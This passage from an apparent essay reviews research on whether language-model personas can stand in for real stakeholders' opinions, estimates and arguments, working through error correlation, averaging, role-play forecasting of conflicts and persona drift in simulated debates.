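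*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows why such scores can mislead. Suppose employees rate their support for a series of proposals from 0 to 100. The average rating for night shifts is 40, but the engineer gives them 70. A model that predicts 42 for the engineer is close to the average but captures almost none of the 30-point difference between the engineer and the average. If the engineer's ratings are close to the average on most other proposals, the model will still have a low overall error.

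Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average from every answer and checked whether models could predict the difference. In four public datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these differences. In every dataset, predicting the average answer for everybody would have been more accurate than using the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

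People are inconsistent, so no predictor could account for all of the variation in their answers. To find out how much was predictable, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people the same questions about four weeks apart. They found that 61% of the variation was stable. A small part of this came from some people giving higher ratings in general, but most was specific to the combination of person and question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. People's own earlier answers accounted for 58% of the variation specific to person and question, and the model accounted for about 10%.

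Giving the model more background information about a person helped only modestly. In one dataset, predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variation when the model had no information about the person, 2.2% when it had their demographics and 4.4% when it had a full record of their earlier surveys. The records contained at least some of the information needed for better predictions, because a simple statistical method accounted for 9.0% using the same records, although it also had other people's answers to the question. Training models further on people's answers made them worse at predicting what was specific to a person.

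Two other studies support this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that predictions of people's personalities often stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) suggests that twins may rely mostly on demographic stereotypes to predict an individual's answers.

The average answer is a demanding benchmark for everyday purposes, because the chief executive doesn't have it, and getting it would require asking many other people the same question. A model may provide a rough substitute, since its average predictions followed people's average answers fairly well (the correlation was 0.77 in one dataset). That could help someone who tends to misjudge what most people think, as the respondents in the climate survey did.

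The models were also much better on some questions than others. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of what was specific to the person, but on the other 29 it recovered less than 1%. Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the personas lacked relevant information on those questions or the model failed to use it. Still, information about a person is likely to be most useful when it bears directly on the question. The engineer's last three project reviews are probably a better guide to their view of the new equipment than a complete personality profile.

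None of these studies asked a friend or colleague to make the same predictions. The experiment with couples, discussed in the case for asking people, found that even partners of ten years made large errors and were too confident. But we can't compare their scores with the models', because the questions differed and knowing what most people think could have helped the couples too.

Medicine comes closest to comparing models with people who know the person being represented. When patients can't speak for themselves, a relative or other surrogate often has to say which treatment the patient would have wanted. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices with 70.5% accuracy after seeing some of their other choices, and describes this as comparable to surrogates. In another of its experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five example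 choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, and notes that research hasn't yet shown how well AI predicts patients' preferences compared with them. These sources disagree so much about how accurate surrogates are that calling GPT-4 comparable to them doesn't tell us much.

For individuals, then, the answer probably depends on how well the decision-maker knows the person. If the chief executive has never met the new sustainability director and has read only a few of their memos, a model may well interpret those memos better. There is no comparable evidence that a model can represent the engineer better than someone who has worked with them for ten years, and the weak results for digital twins give little reason to expect it.

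### What they would argue

Park and colleagues' assumption is about arguments, where there is the least evidence. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which people and models list the arguments someone would give and researchers compare both lists with what that person says. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* acknowledges that its benchmarks measure opinions, so they can't show whether real people would make the arguments its personas produced.

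Results on how well models reproduce people's opinions don't easily transfer to their arguments, because a persona can take the right side for the wrong reason. For example, a simulated finance director might oppose an investment, as a real one would, but argue that the technology is unproven, which is the objection an engineer would raise.

Amin and colleagues found a case in which a model's reasoning led to a wrong answer. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to estimate the percentage of non-binary people who would find a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. The model reasoned that the comment was aimed at men, that non-binary people aren't men, and that they would therefore mind less. It estimated 42%, but 89% of them found the comment toxic. Although each step sounds sensible, people were apparently reacting to the comment's hostility rather than working out whether it applied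 to them.

Amin and colleagues call the underlying problem criterion drift. The model starts to work out how people *ought* to react according to the definitions in its instructions, instead of estimating how they would react. Reasoning at length improved some models' estimates and made others' worse, depending on the direction in which they were already biased. Synthetic deliberation may be particularly prone to criterion drift because it constantly asks personas to give reasons. A simulated engineer, for example, could raise the objections that follow logically from being an engineer and miss the real engineer's main concern, such as a supplier who let the team down last year.

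In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) come closest to testing arguments. They wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh, on subjects such as secularism, land disputes and the uprising of July 2024. Seven models answered as, for example, a supporter of one of the two main parties, a Buddhist or a woman. People who identified with the same descriptions answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators then judged whether each response answered the question fully.

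About 87% of the people's responses passed, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for the worst. The worst model passed only about a quarter of the time when it played a Buddhist or a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. The personas were also too cheerful, using words like "freedom" and "harmony" more often than people did and words like "violence" and "corruption" less often. This is a concern for a decision-maker who consults personas to hear objections, because the simulated maintenance crew may complain more politely, and about less serious things, than the real one.

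But Prama and colleagues compared the models with people speaking for themselves, so their study supports asking the people concerned. It doesn't show that imagining their views works better than using a model. A manager in London who tried to answer as a Buddhist in Bangladesh might have passed far less often than GPT-5. The annotators also judged how complete an answer was, not whether it included the reasons group members consider most important.

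In a proper test, researchers would describe a proposed investment to a number of the engineers and record every objection they raised. Managers who knew the engineers would each list the objections they expected, and so would a model that had read the managers' notes. The researchers could then use the same two measures as in the study of emotions: how many of the predicted objections an engineer raised, and how many of the engineer's objections each list contained. The lists would have to be the same length, because a model could easily find most of the real objections by writing fifty. People who didn't know where the objections came from would decide which ones matched.

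The result would probably vary with the kind of argument. Models should be good at objections any competent engineer might raise, such as corrosion, spare parts or the gap between laboratory tests and daily use, and worse at objections that depend on this plant and these people. If so, reasonable emulation would hold only for the general part of the engineer's case, and a single overall score would not show this.

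The chief executive can test this without waiting for researchers. Before each of the next few conversations with the engineer, they could write down five objections they expect and have the model suggest five more from the same briefing, then count how many from each list the engineer raises. The engineer should speak before seeing either list, because people easily agree with an objection that someone else has already written down.

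## How good does the simulation have to be?

Park and colleagues don't say how much worse than a person a language model can be at playing a perspective and still be worth consulting. For numerical estimates, such as the tonnes of carbon the equipment would save, fairly simple statistics shows that the model can be a good deal less accurate than the person using it and still be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes. Arguments can't be averaged, so they need a separate calculation.

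### A second guess that is worse than the first

Herzog and Hertwig, whose students dated historical events twice, worked out how bad a second guess can be before averaging it with the first makes the estimate worse. Suppose the equipment would really save 100 tonnes and the chief executive's first guess is 110. A second guess of 80 is twice as far out, but the average is 95, which cuts the error from 10 to 5. A second guess of 70 gives an average of 90, so the error is 10 again. The average is worse than the first guess if the second guess is below 70 or above 110.

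Herzog and Hertwig call the range from 70 to 110 the gain range. A second guess on the opposite side of the truth from the first helps if its error is less than three times the first guess's error, while one on the same side helps only if its error is smaller than the first's. Averaging in a more accurate second guess therefore always helps.

The range of second guesses that help is four times as wide as the error in the first guess, so it shrinks as the first guess improves. A chief executive whose first guess is 102 benefits only from second guesses between 94 and 102. This fits the finding that imagining a disagreeing friend improves estimates on difficult questions and worsens them on easy ones.

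Nobody can check whether a particular guess falls inside the range without knowing the true answer. The chief executive can only adopt a policy, such as always averaging their own guess with the model's estimate, and check whether it improves accuracy over many questions.

### Averaging or choosing

The main alternative policy is to decide which source is more accurate and rely on it alone. In 2009, Soll and Larrick published a model of when averaging does better than choosing, and Herzog and Hertwig summarise it in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2014). It has three parameters:

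- p is the probability that the decision-maker correctly identifies the more accurate source.
- A is the accuracy ratio, which is the larger of the two sources' errors divided by the smaller.
- Br is the bracketing rate, which is how often the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. A low rate means that the sources' errors are redundant.

As a simplified example, suppose the chief executive always misses by 10 tonnes and the model always misses by 13, so A is 1.3. Their average is out by 11.5 tonnes when both miss in the same direction, but by only 1.5 when they miss in opposite directions. If they bracket the truth on 15% of questions, averaging gives a mean error of 10 tonnes, the same as always relying on the chief executive. Above 15%, averaging is more accurate than even someone who always chooses the better source.

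A person who chooses correctly only 80% of the time can expect to be out by 10.6 tonnes, and averaging beats that once the bracketing rate passes 9%. With errors of constant size, averaging wins whenever

Br > (A − 1)(p − ½)

Real errors vary in size, so the real thresholds will differ. But averaging still looks better when the two sources are about equally accurate, when they often err in opposite directions, and when it is hard to tell which is more accurate.

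Herzog and Hertwig applied the full model to people who had estimated the same quantities twice, the second time after considering why their first estimate might be wrong. The two sets of estimates were about equally accurate, so choosing well between them had little benefit, and averaging did slightly better than even perfect choice. Someone could still do better by averaging on some questions and choosing on others, but Herzog and Hertwig report that people don't seem able to tell which questions call for which method. A chief executive who uses the language model's estimate only when it sounds right is trying to make that distinction.

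### How much worse than you the model can be

The bracketing rate shows how often two errors partly cancel, but not by how much. For that, it is easier to use the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which gives large misses extra weight. If neither the person nor the model tends to be too high or too low overall, the average of their estimates has

mean squared error = (σ_H² + σ_M² + 2rσ_Hσ_M) / 4

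where σ_H is the typical size of the person's errors, σ_M is the typical size of the model's, and r is the correlation between them.

In an invented example, the chief executive's typical error is 10 tonnes and the model's is 13, so their mean squared errors are 100 and 169. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.2, the average of the two estimates has a mean squared error of 80.25. If the chief executive instead averages their first guess with a second, equally accurate one, r might be 0.9 because both guesses come from the same person. That average has a mean squared error of 95, so the model's estimate helps more than the second guess, even though it is less accurate.

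The formula also supplies the threshold missing from Park and colleagues' argument. Averaging with the model beats the person's own first estimate as long as

σ_M / σ_H < √(3 + r²) − r

| Correlation between the person's errors and the model's | How large the model's typical error can be, as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 |
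| 1 | 1.00 |

When the correlation (r) between the person's errors and the model's is −1, they always err in opposite directions, and the model helps as long as its error is less than three times the person's, the same factor as in the gain range. When r is 1, the model always errs in the same direction as the person, so it has to be more accurate than the person to help. "Somewhat less effective" could therefore mean 5% worse or 54% worse, depending on r.

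Beating the first estimate is too easy a test if the chief executive could readily make a second guess alone. In the invented case, the model has to bring the squared error below 95, not just below 100. If r is 0.2, it does this as long as its typical error is below 14.9 tonnes. If its typical error is 13 tonnes, r has to be below 0.43.

These thresholds assume that both estimates get equal weight. In the invented case, the best weighting would put about a third on the model and reduce the error to 74.8. Even a model beyond the threshold can help a little if it gets the right weight and its errors aren't too similar to the person's.

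But the chief executive doesn't know the right weight. They can easily ask a model for a hundred forecasts and compare them with their own, but finding out which forecasts were right takes time and money. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses what a decision-maker can safely do in this position. It assumes that the decision-maker knows how good their own forecasts are and how they relate to the model's, but knows only a minimum for how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth.

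If the person's errors and the model's are negatively correlated, there is always some weight on the model that is guaranteed to reduce the expected error. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the model's minimum quality is high enough, and the person's own forecasts are noisy enough, to offset the correlation. An expert with precise judgment may therefore have no weight that is guaranteed to help, even when the model would in fact have helped.

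### Three imagined voices against six personas

With several voices, the errors of the voices also have to differ from one another. Amin and colleagues' formula for averaged estimates of toxicity applies here too. If k voices share a bias b, and their remaining errors have a typical size of σ and a correlation of ρ, their average has

mean squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The bracket comes from adding up the voices' errors. Each of the k voices contributes its own variance, σ², and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρσ². Dividing the total by k² leaves σ² times the bracket.

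In a second invented case, the chief executive imagines the estimates of three colleagues. Each estimate has a typical error of 10 tonnes, and ρ is 0.8 because one mind produced all three. With no shared bias, the expected squared error of their average is 100 × (0.8 + 0.2/3), or 86.7. If a language model plays six personas instead, each estimate is less accurate, with a typical error of 12 tonnes, but the errors are less correlated, with ρ at 0.4. The expected squared error of their average is then 144 × (0.4 + 0.6/6), or 72.

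Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the same algebra to calculate how many fully independent voices a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The six personas are equivalent to two independent voices, and the three imagined colleagues to 1.15. The personas have a lower error because there are six of them. With only three, their error would be 86.4, almost the same as for the three imagined colleagues. Imagining six colleagues would reduce the error only to 83.3, and no number of them could bring it below 80.

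The result is fairly fragile. It reverses if the personas share a bias of more than about 3.8 tonnes (3.8 squared is roughly the difference between 86.7 and 72), if ρ is above 0.52, or if the typical error is above 13.2 tonnes.

On the other hand, assuming that the imagined voices have no bias favors the chief executive. If hopes for the project raise every imagined estimate by 5 tonnes, the imagined panel's error rises to 111.7, and the personas could all be up to 6.3 tonnes too high before they did worse than the imagined panel. The comparison therefore depends on which panel has the larger shared bias, and by how much.

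### Does anyone know the real numbers?

Researchers have measured some of these correlations, though mostly on tasks that don't much resemble a chief executive's.

The bracketing rates from the experiment on historical dates give a rough estimate of the correlation between the errors in a person's first and second guesses. If both guesses follow a bell curve centred on the truth, the correlation is the cosine of π times the bracketing rate. The 13.6% rate for students who considered why they might be wrong implies a correlation of about 0.91, and the 7.9% rate for those who simply guessed again implies 0.97. The invented figure of 0.9 is therefore realistic, but the 0.8 for imagined colleagues may be too low.

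For two different students, whose rate was 17.6%, the same calculation gives 0.85. That is uncomfortably high, because it suggests that on some questions almost everyone is wrong in the same direction. A model trained on what people wrote could be wrong in that direction too.

The correlation between one person's estimates isn't fixed, however. Herzog and Hertwig describe a 1930s experiment in which Stroop asked people to rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, with some people repeating the task up to 50 times. Averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging different people's, because nobody could remember how they had ranked the weights before. Later studies found that more time between guesses can also help. People with a smaller working memory even gain more from averaging their own estimates, probably because each estimate draws on a smaller sample of what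 they know. The limited memory that Park and colleagues treat as a handicap is useful here because it makes a person's second estimate more independent of the first.

The invented correlation of 0.4 between personas also has some support. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave 31 personas 200 questions about which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen personas were practitioners, such as a literary critic and an ethicist, and 13 were lay people, such as a taxi driver and a pirate. The researchers ran every persona on three small open models. Within a single model, the average correlation between personas' errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.62, depending on the model and the type of persona. That range includes 0.4, but it also includes 0.52, the correlation at which the six personas stop being better than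 the three imagined colleagues.

With the three models combined, the practitioners were slightly less accurate individually than the lay people (71.0% against 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46) and their majority vote was more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%). The formula predicts this pattern. But the accuracy differences are between one and two questions out of 200, and on one of the three models the lay people's vote was slightly better.

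Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee more independent judgments. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. On two other sets of questions, the panel was 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46.

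Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, about twice the figure for the models. This estimate treats the people as interchangeable. Kohli didn't test personas, but suggests that they might change the correlations.

Better models may make less independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed a third as well. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies built them. Replacing a weak model in a panel with a strong one could therefore reduce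 σ and increase ρ.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research in which individual accuracy alone didn't determine how well a group of forecasting models performed, because the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger but redundant one.

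In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), 15 models forecast 94 events that took place after their training data ended. The plain average of their forecasts scored 0.313, where lower is better. A weighted average, with weights learned from earlier questions, scored 0.241. The method tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and hardly took accuracy into account. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the weighted average was only slightly better than an uninformed guess, and the plain average was worse.

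*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation between models from different companies. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research.

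Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from the questions themselves. When something unlikely happens, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Suppose two forecasters who know nothing about the events guess independently, with answers scattered at random around 50%, typically 20 points away. If the events happen half the time, the forecasters' errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. So 0.77 is weak evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs, and the human figures may come from a different kind of question. The correlation does still mean that averaging the three models' forecasts removes little error.

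### The person and the model

For someone consulting a model, the correlation that matters most is between the model's errors and a person's, but few studies measure it. Byun and Wilder did, using forecasts of the results of 43 social-science experiments. They found a correlation of 0.216 between people's errors and GPT-5-mini's, very close to the invented 0.2.

The model's errors were different enough from the people's, but they were too large. Its mean squared error was 0.0285 and the people's was 0.0104, so its typical error was 1.66 times theirs, above the threshold of 1.53 for a correlation of 0.216. If neither had an overall bias, a plain average would have had a mean squared error of about 0.0116, slightly worse than the people's forecasts alone.

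Byun and Wilder then tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing the prompt. The most effective prompt asked for an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. This increased the model's own error to 0.0351, which is 1.84 times the people's typical error, but it also changed the correlation to −0.338, which raises the threshold to 2.1 times. A plain average would therefore now have helped.

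But the contrary model helped less than this suggests. Correcting the people's forecasts for their usual errors, without a model, reduced their error to 0.00524. Adding the contrary model reduced it only a little further, to 0.00490. The contrary model was also the only case in 12 attempts where changing the prompt made the correlation negative, so a chief executive can't count on getting independent errors by asking for them.

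On a second set of questions, from the ForecastBench benchmark, Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.963 between people and GPT-5. If that were typical, a model would have to be almost as accurate as the person to help. But the people's recorded error was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by always answering 50%, which is hard to believe of expert forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives another reason for caution. A model may have seen people's forecasts during training or found them in a search, and a model that copies a forecast also copies its error.

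Shared bias seems common. All three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of a yes answer by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their bias was 0.18 to 0.35 times the spread of their errors. In the invented case, the six personas lose their advantage when this ratio passes 0.32, so biases of this size could matter.

*Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, from sampling the same models repeatedly. The median of a model's answers was usually more accurate than a single answer. But when the models forecast how each American state would vote in 2024, even the median favoured the Democrats overall. A panel made from one of those models could have agreed on the wrong winner in several states, and its unanimity could have made the forecast seem reliable. The models are now old, so current ones may not have this particular bias.

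Two of the invented numbers, the 0.9 for a person's own second guess and the 0.4 between personas, are plausible. One good measurement supports the 0.2 between person and model, but it comes from a task on which the model was too inaccurate for a plain average to help. Nobody has measured any of these for stakeholder personas estimating the consequences of a business decision.

### Arguments don't average

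Two estimates that are wrong in opposite directions can average out to a good one, but combining a bad argument for the investment with a bad argument against it doesn't produce a good argument. When the chief executive uses personas to surface arguments, their usefulness depends on how many relevant considerations they add and how much effort it takes to find those among the rest.

Suppose 20 considerations bear on the investment. Working alone, the chief executive thinks of eight, and imagining the three colleagues brings the total to ten. Reading a transcript instead adds five to the original eight, making 13, but the transcript also contains six points that are irrelevant or wrong.

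This transcript is poor by the standards of faithful simulation, because more than half of its unfamiliar points are useless and it still misses seven relevant considerations. But it adds five considerations, while imagination added two. Even if it added only three, it would be better than imagination, provided the chief executive could easily spot the useless points.

That proviso matters a great deal. If the chief executive can't tell good points from bad and accepts half of each, the result is an average of 10.5 relevant considerations, hardly more than imagination produced, and three false ones. A false consideration can do more harm than a missing one if it leads the firm to reject a good investment.

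Personas can be very weak individually and still be useful together. The chief executive's list is missing twelve considerations. If six personas each find one of the twelve, independently and at random, they will find about five different ones in total. If all six find the same one, the panel adds only that one. Overlap therefore limits the range of a panel's arguments, much as correlated errors limit the accuracy of its estimates. A blind spot common to all the personas works like a shared bias, because adding more personas won't reveal it.

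The count also treats all considerations as equal. If the one about maintenance would stop the project, a transcript that adds only that one is worth more than a transcript that adds five minor points. A persona's accuracy also isn't much of a guide to what it can contribute. The least accurate persona in Upravitelev and colleagues' study was a feminist literary critic. They suggest that it may have picked up valid aspects of the stories that didn't count towards the benchmark's answers. Such a persona only adds error to a vote, but it may be the most valuable one to a reader looking for ideas.

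Upravitelev and colleagues also come closest to measuring coverage. Across the three models, 97% to nearly 100% of the questions got a right answer from at least one of the 31 personas, but the majority answer was right on only 60% to 74%. The model with the best coverage had the least accurate majority.

Because each question had only two possible answers, this is weaker support than it appears for reading every voice instead of counting votes. If five people answered by tossing coins, at least one would be right 97% of the time. Voices that disagree at random easily achieve coverage, but that doesn't help a reader who can't tell which of them is right. A better test would use open questions with many relevant considerations, and count only those that readers recognised as relevant.

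### What to ask of a model instead

When a model voices other perspectives to produce estimates, emulating those perspectives reasonably well matters less than making errors unlike the decision-maker's and keeping any bias the voices share small. If the voices offer arguments instead, the reader has to be able to discard what is wrong.

The chief executive could roughly check the first two conditions on twenty finished projects whose results were never made public, since published results may be in the model's training data. The chief executive and the personas would each estimate what every project saved before the chief executive looked up the results. If neither set of estimates is biased, a correlation of 0.2 between their errors would put the true figure between the chief executive's estimate and the personas' average on about nine of the twenty projects. If the personas are too high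 on nearly every project, they share a bias, which the chief executive can at least subtract next time.

The reader's judgment is harder to test, and it is most likely to fail where the personas could help most. A chief executive who knows too little about maintenance to think of the engineer's objection may also know too little to judge it.

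## Do separate voices and their exchange add anything?

In synthetic deliberation, each perspective has its own speaker, and the speakers answer one another. A chief executive could instead ask a model for the main objections to the investment. The best reason to expect separate speakers and an exchange to help is research showing that people predict the outcome of a conflict far better by acting it out than by thinking it through.

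### Acting out a conflict

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Participants read about real conflicts, thought about how each party would see the situation, and predicted what the parties would decide. Across nine conflicts, 103 students of organisational behaviour made 107 forecasts and got 33% right. A second group of 27 naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and got 31% right. Guessing would have got 28% right, and with samples of this size a gap of three to five points could easily be due to chance.

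When groups of novices role-played the people in the same conflicts and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. The published version, *Role Thinking*, concludes that thinking hard about a conflict isn't enough to predict what the groups in it will decide. Role thinking, in which one person considers everybody's position, is close to imagined deliberation, while acting the conflict out resembles synthetic deliberation with a person in place of each persona.

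*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) describes the acting method, which Green calls simulated interaction. In one case, from 1975, Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them together. Students played the parties, and their decision became the forecast. Other students and experts in game theory read the description without acting it out and picked the most likely decision from a list. Green disguised the names and excluded anyone who recognised the real case. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

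| Conflict | Guessing | Students alone | Game theorists | Students playing the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union against the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Sports players' pay plan | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker hoping to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers divided over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
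| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |

The players did best on every conflict, though they were wrong about the artists' union more than half the time. Green then combined the simulations of each conflict into a single forecast, and seven of the eight forecasts were right. When he asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, their median guess was lower for student players (40%) than for game theorists (50%).

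Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many students act them out, and each percentage in the last column comes from only 10 to 22 simulations. Simulations also differ from solo forecasts in several ways at once. They involve more people (Green tested the pay grievance with 50 students in ten simulations), have them talk to each other, and give each of them one side to defend. Green had no group that discussed a conflict without playing parts, so we can't tell which of these matters most. The number of people alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Only 15% of the 68 solo forecasts about the appliance maker were right, so a vote among five of those students would usually have been wrong too.

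Other criticisms seem less serious. Green knew how the conflicts had ended when he wrote the descriptions and could have included hints, but the students working alone read the same descriptions. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) argued that biases in Green's earlier study favoured the game theorists, which would make role-playing's real advantage larger than it appeared. Armstrong later co-wrote the role-thinking study with Green, so his assessment isn't independent.

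The players may succeed because they respond to offers and threats that somebody has really made. A person working alone has to guess the offer, then the response, then the response to that, and can go wrong at each step. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. But students have little in common with the rulers of Iraq and Syria, and 90% of their simulations ended as the real dispute did. If real replies matter more than resemblance, even a mediocre persona might help, as long as it responds to what the other personas write.

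Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with language models. The closest study is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which models and human experts played the same wargame. Their choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree for about half of the possible actions. On the first move, though, the simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and some were more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The study shows how closely the models resembled human players, but not whether either would have predicted a real crisis. To test that, researchers would need disguised conflicts that ended after the models were trained, because a model is much more likely than a student to recognise an older one, such as the 1975 dispute over the Euphrates.

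### Six personas in a room

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* offers some evidence on whether personas respond to each other. The study, whose Korean personas were a poor match for national surveys, had six of them debate a policy question, three on each side. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds, in random order, and could see the whole transcript. Before the debate and after every round, each persona privately chose a side, outside the conversation.

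The debates appeared to go well. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and the even split became a clear majority on six of the seven questions. The personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Two models from other companies classified 70% of first-round turns and 94% of third-round turns as engaging with a specific earlier point.

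As a control, the researchers then ran the same personas in a sealed monologue, where each saw only its own earlier turns. If the personas had been persuading each other, these rooms should have ended differently. In five of the six models, they ended in nearly the same place, differing on average by no more than half a persona per room. When the researchers repeated the survey question without any speaking in between, 16% of answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. So the personas moved because they kept writing about the question, and being able to read what the others wrote made little difference.

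The transcripts gave no sign of this. The judges rated the monologues slightly higher than the debates on how well they justified their claims (2.15 against 1.95 out of 3). They also rated rooms where nobody changed sides as more respectful and more responsive than rooms where somebody did. The ratings are shaky, because two human annotators hardly agreed about justification. Still, a chief executive who reads a courteous, attentive exchange can't assume that any of the executives in it influenced another.

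Hearing the other personas changed the result by about a third of a persona per room, beyond the normal variation between reruns. Most of this change came from the question of whether to protect the environment through stronger penalties or voluntary efforts, the only question that split the personas fairly evenly in the survey. Exchange may therefore matter more when the model doesn't already lean strongly one way.

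### Persona drift

On six of the seven questions, rooms also ended with similar views whether they began unanimous for one position, unanimous for the other, or evenly split. In the most striking case, all six GPT-6-luna personas in each room began by wanting a better school curriculum before more childcare, and all six ended up wanting childcare first.

This is persona drift, where a persona gradually moves away from the view it started with. The Korean researchers cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which found that simulated partisans drifted towards the model's own stance, whatever their persona. Drift of that kind doesn't explain all the Korean results. GPT-4.1-mini without a persona always preferred reserved homes for families over easier housing loans, and so did most of its personas in the survey. Yet its rooms ended with about four of six personas favouring the loans.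 A chief executive therefore can't correct for drift just by asking the model for its own opinion first.

When the researchers added a line to the prompt reminding each persona in the first round which side it supported, far fewer personas moved in every model, and with GPT-6-sol movement fell to zero in almost every condition. The personas' own earlier statements seem to keep them from moving. In another test, personas opened by arguing for their side, and none switched. Hiding a persona's own turns from it when it next chose a side brought movement back to 47%, while hiding a like-minded colleague's turns had no effect. The researchers can't say whether the personas were being consistent, had persuaded themselves, or were treating the reminder as an instruction.

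The three executives in the green-technology case have their positions written into the prompt, so they would probably behave like the personas with the reminder. The finance director might oppose the investment for three rounds because the model is following the prompt and staying consistent with the director's earlier statements. Without the reminder, the director might come to support the investment, but that might have happened even if the other executives had said nothing. The chief executive could not tell from either outcome whether the sustainability director made a good argument.

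(The personas debated with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Models that reason before each turn might pay more attention to one another.)

### A real panel and six simulated ones

The same researchers also compared their method with a real deliberation. In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Surveys recorded the panel's opinion before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation.

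For each of six models, the researchers built 498 personas from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. They gave the personas a short summary of each side's case and then had them debate in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, leaving out anyone who didn't choose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Lowest and highest of the six models |
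|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |
| After sealed monologues instead | | 27.9 to 48.6 |
| After discussion, with the first position restated | | 43.2 to 53.8 |

The real panel kept its majority for resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Discussion moved the two best simulations away from the panel, from within about four points of it after the personas read the summaries to 14 and 16 points below it after the debate. Sealed monologues again came within 9 points of the debates. Reminding the personas which side the real respondents had taken in the first survey gave five of the six models a majority for resuming, but mostly because the personas took the side they were told to.

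This test is imperfect. People on the panel may have switched in both directions while the total stayed steady, and the organisers didn't release the individual records that would show it. The panel also had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators, which the simulation lacked. But the models' recall of the case doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. Although all six could state that the real panel had recommended resuming, giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel.

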